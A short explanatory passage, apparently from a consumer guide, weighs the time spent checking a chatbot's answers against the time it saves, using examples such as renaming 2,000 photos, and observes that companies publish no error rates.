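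Checking also takes time, and for a simple fact it can take all the time the chatbot saved. Much less of that time is lost when the task is long and the check is short. Renaming 2,000 photos by hand at 10 seconds each would take more than five and a half hours, so a 10-minute check still leaves nearly all the time saved. Spending 30 minutes reading a court case is worthwhile if finding it would have taken an afternoon.

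Before asking, users can estimate how long the answer will take to check. If they expect checking to take as long as the work, they can do the work themselves or use the chatbot only for the parts that are quick to check. They can also skip the check when a mistake would hardly matter, or when other people's tests show that the chatbot is very rarely wrong on that kind of request. Users need some idea of the error rate to skip it for the second reason, and the companies' help pages don't give one.
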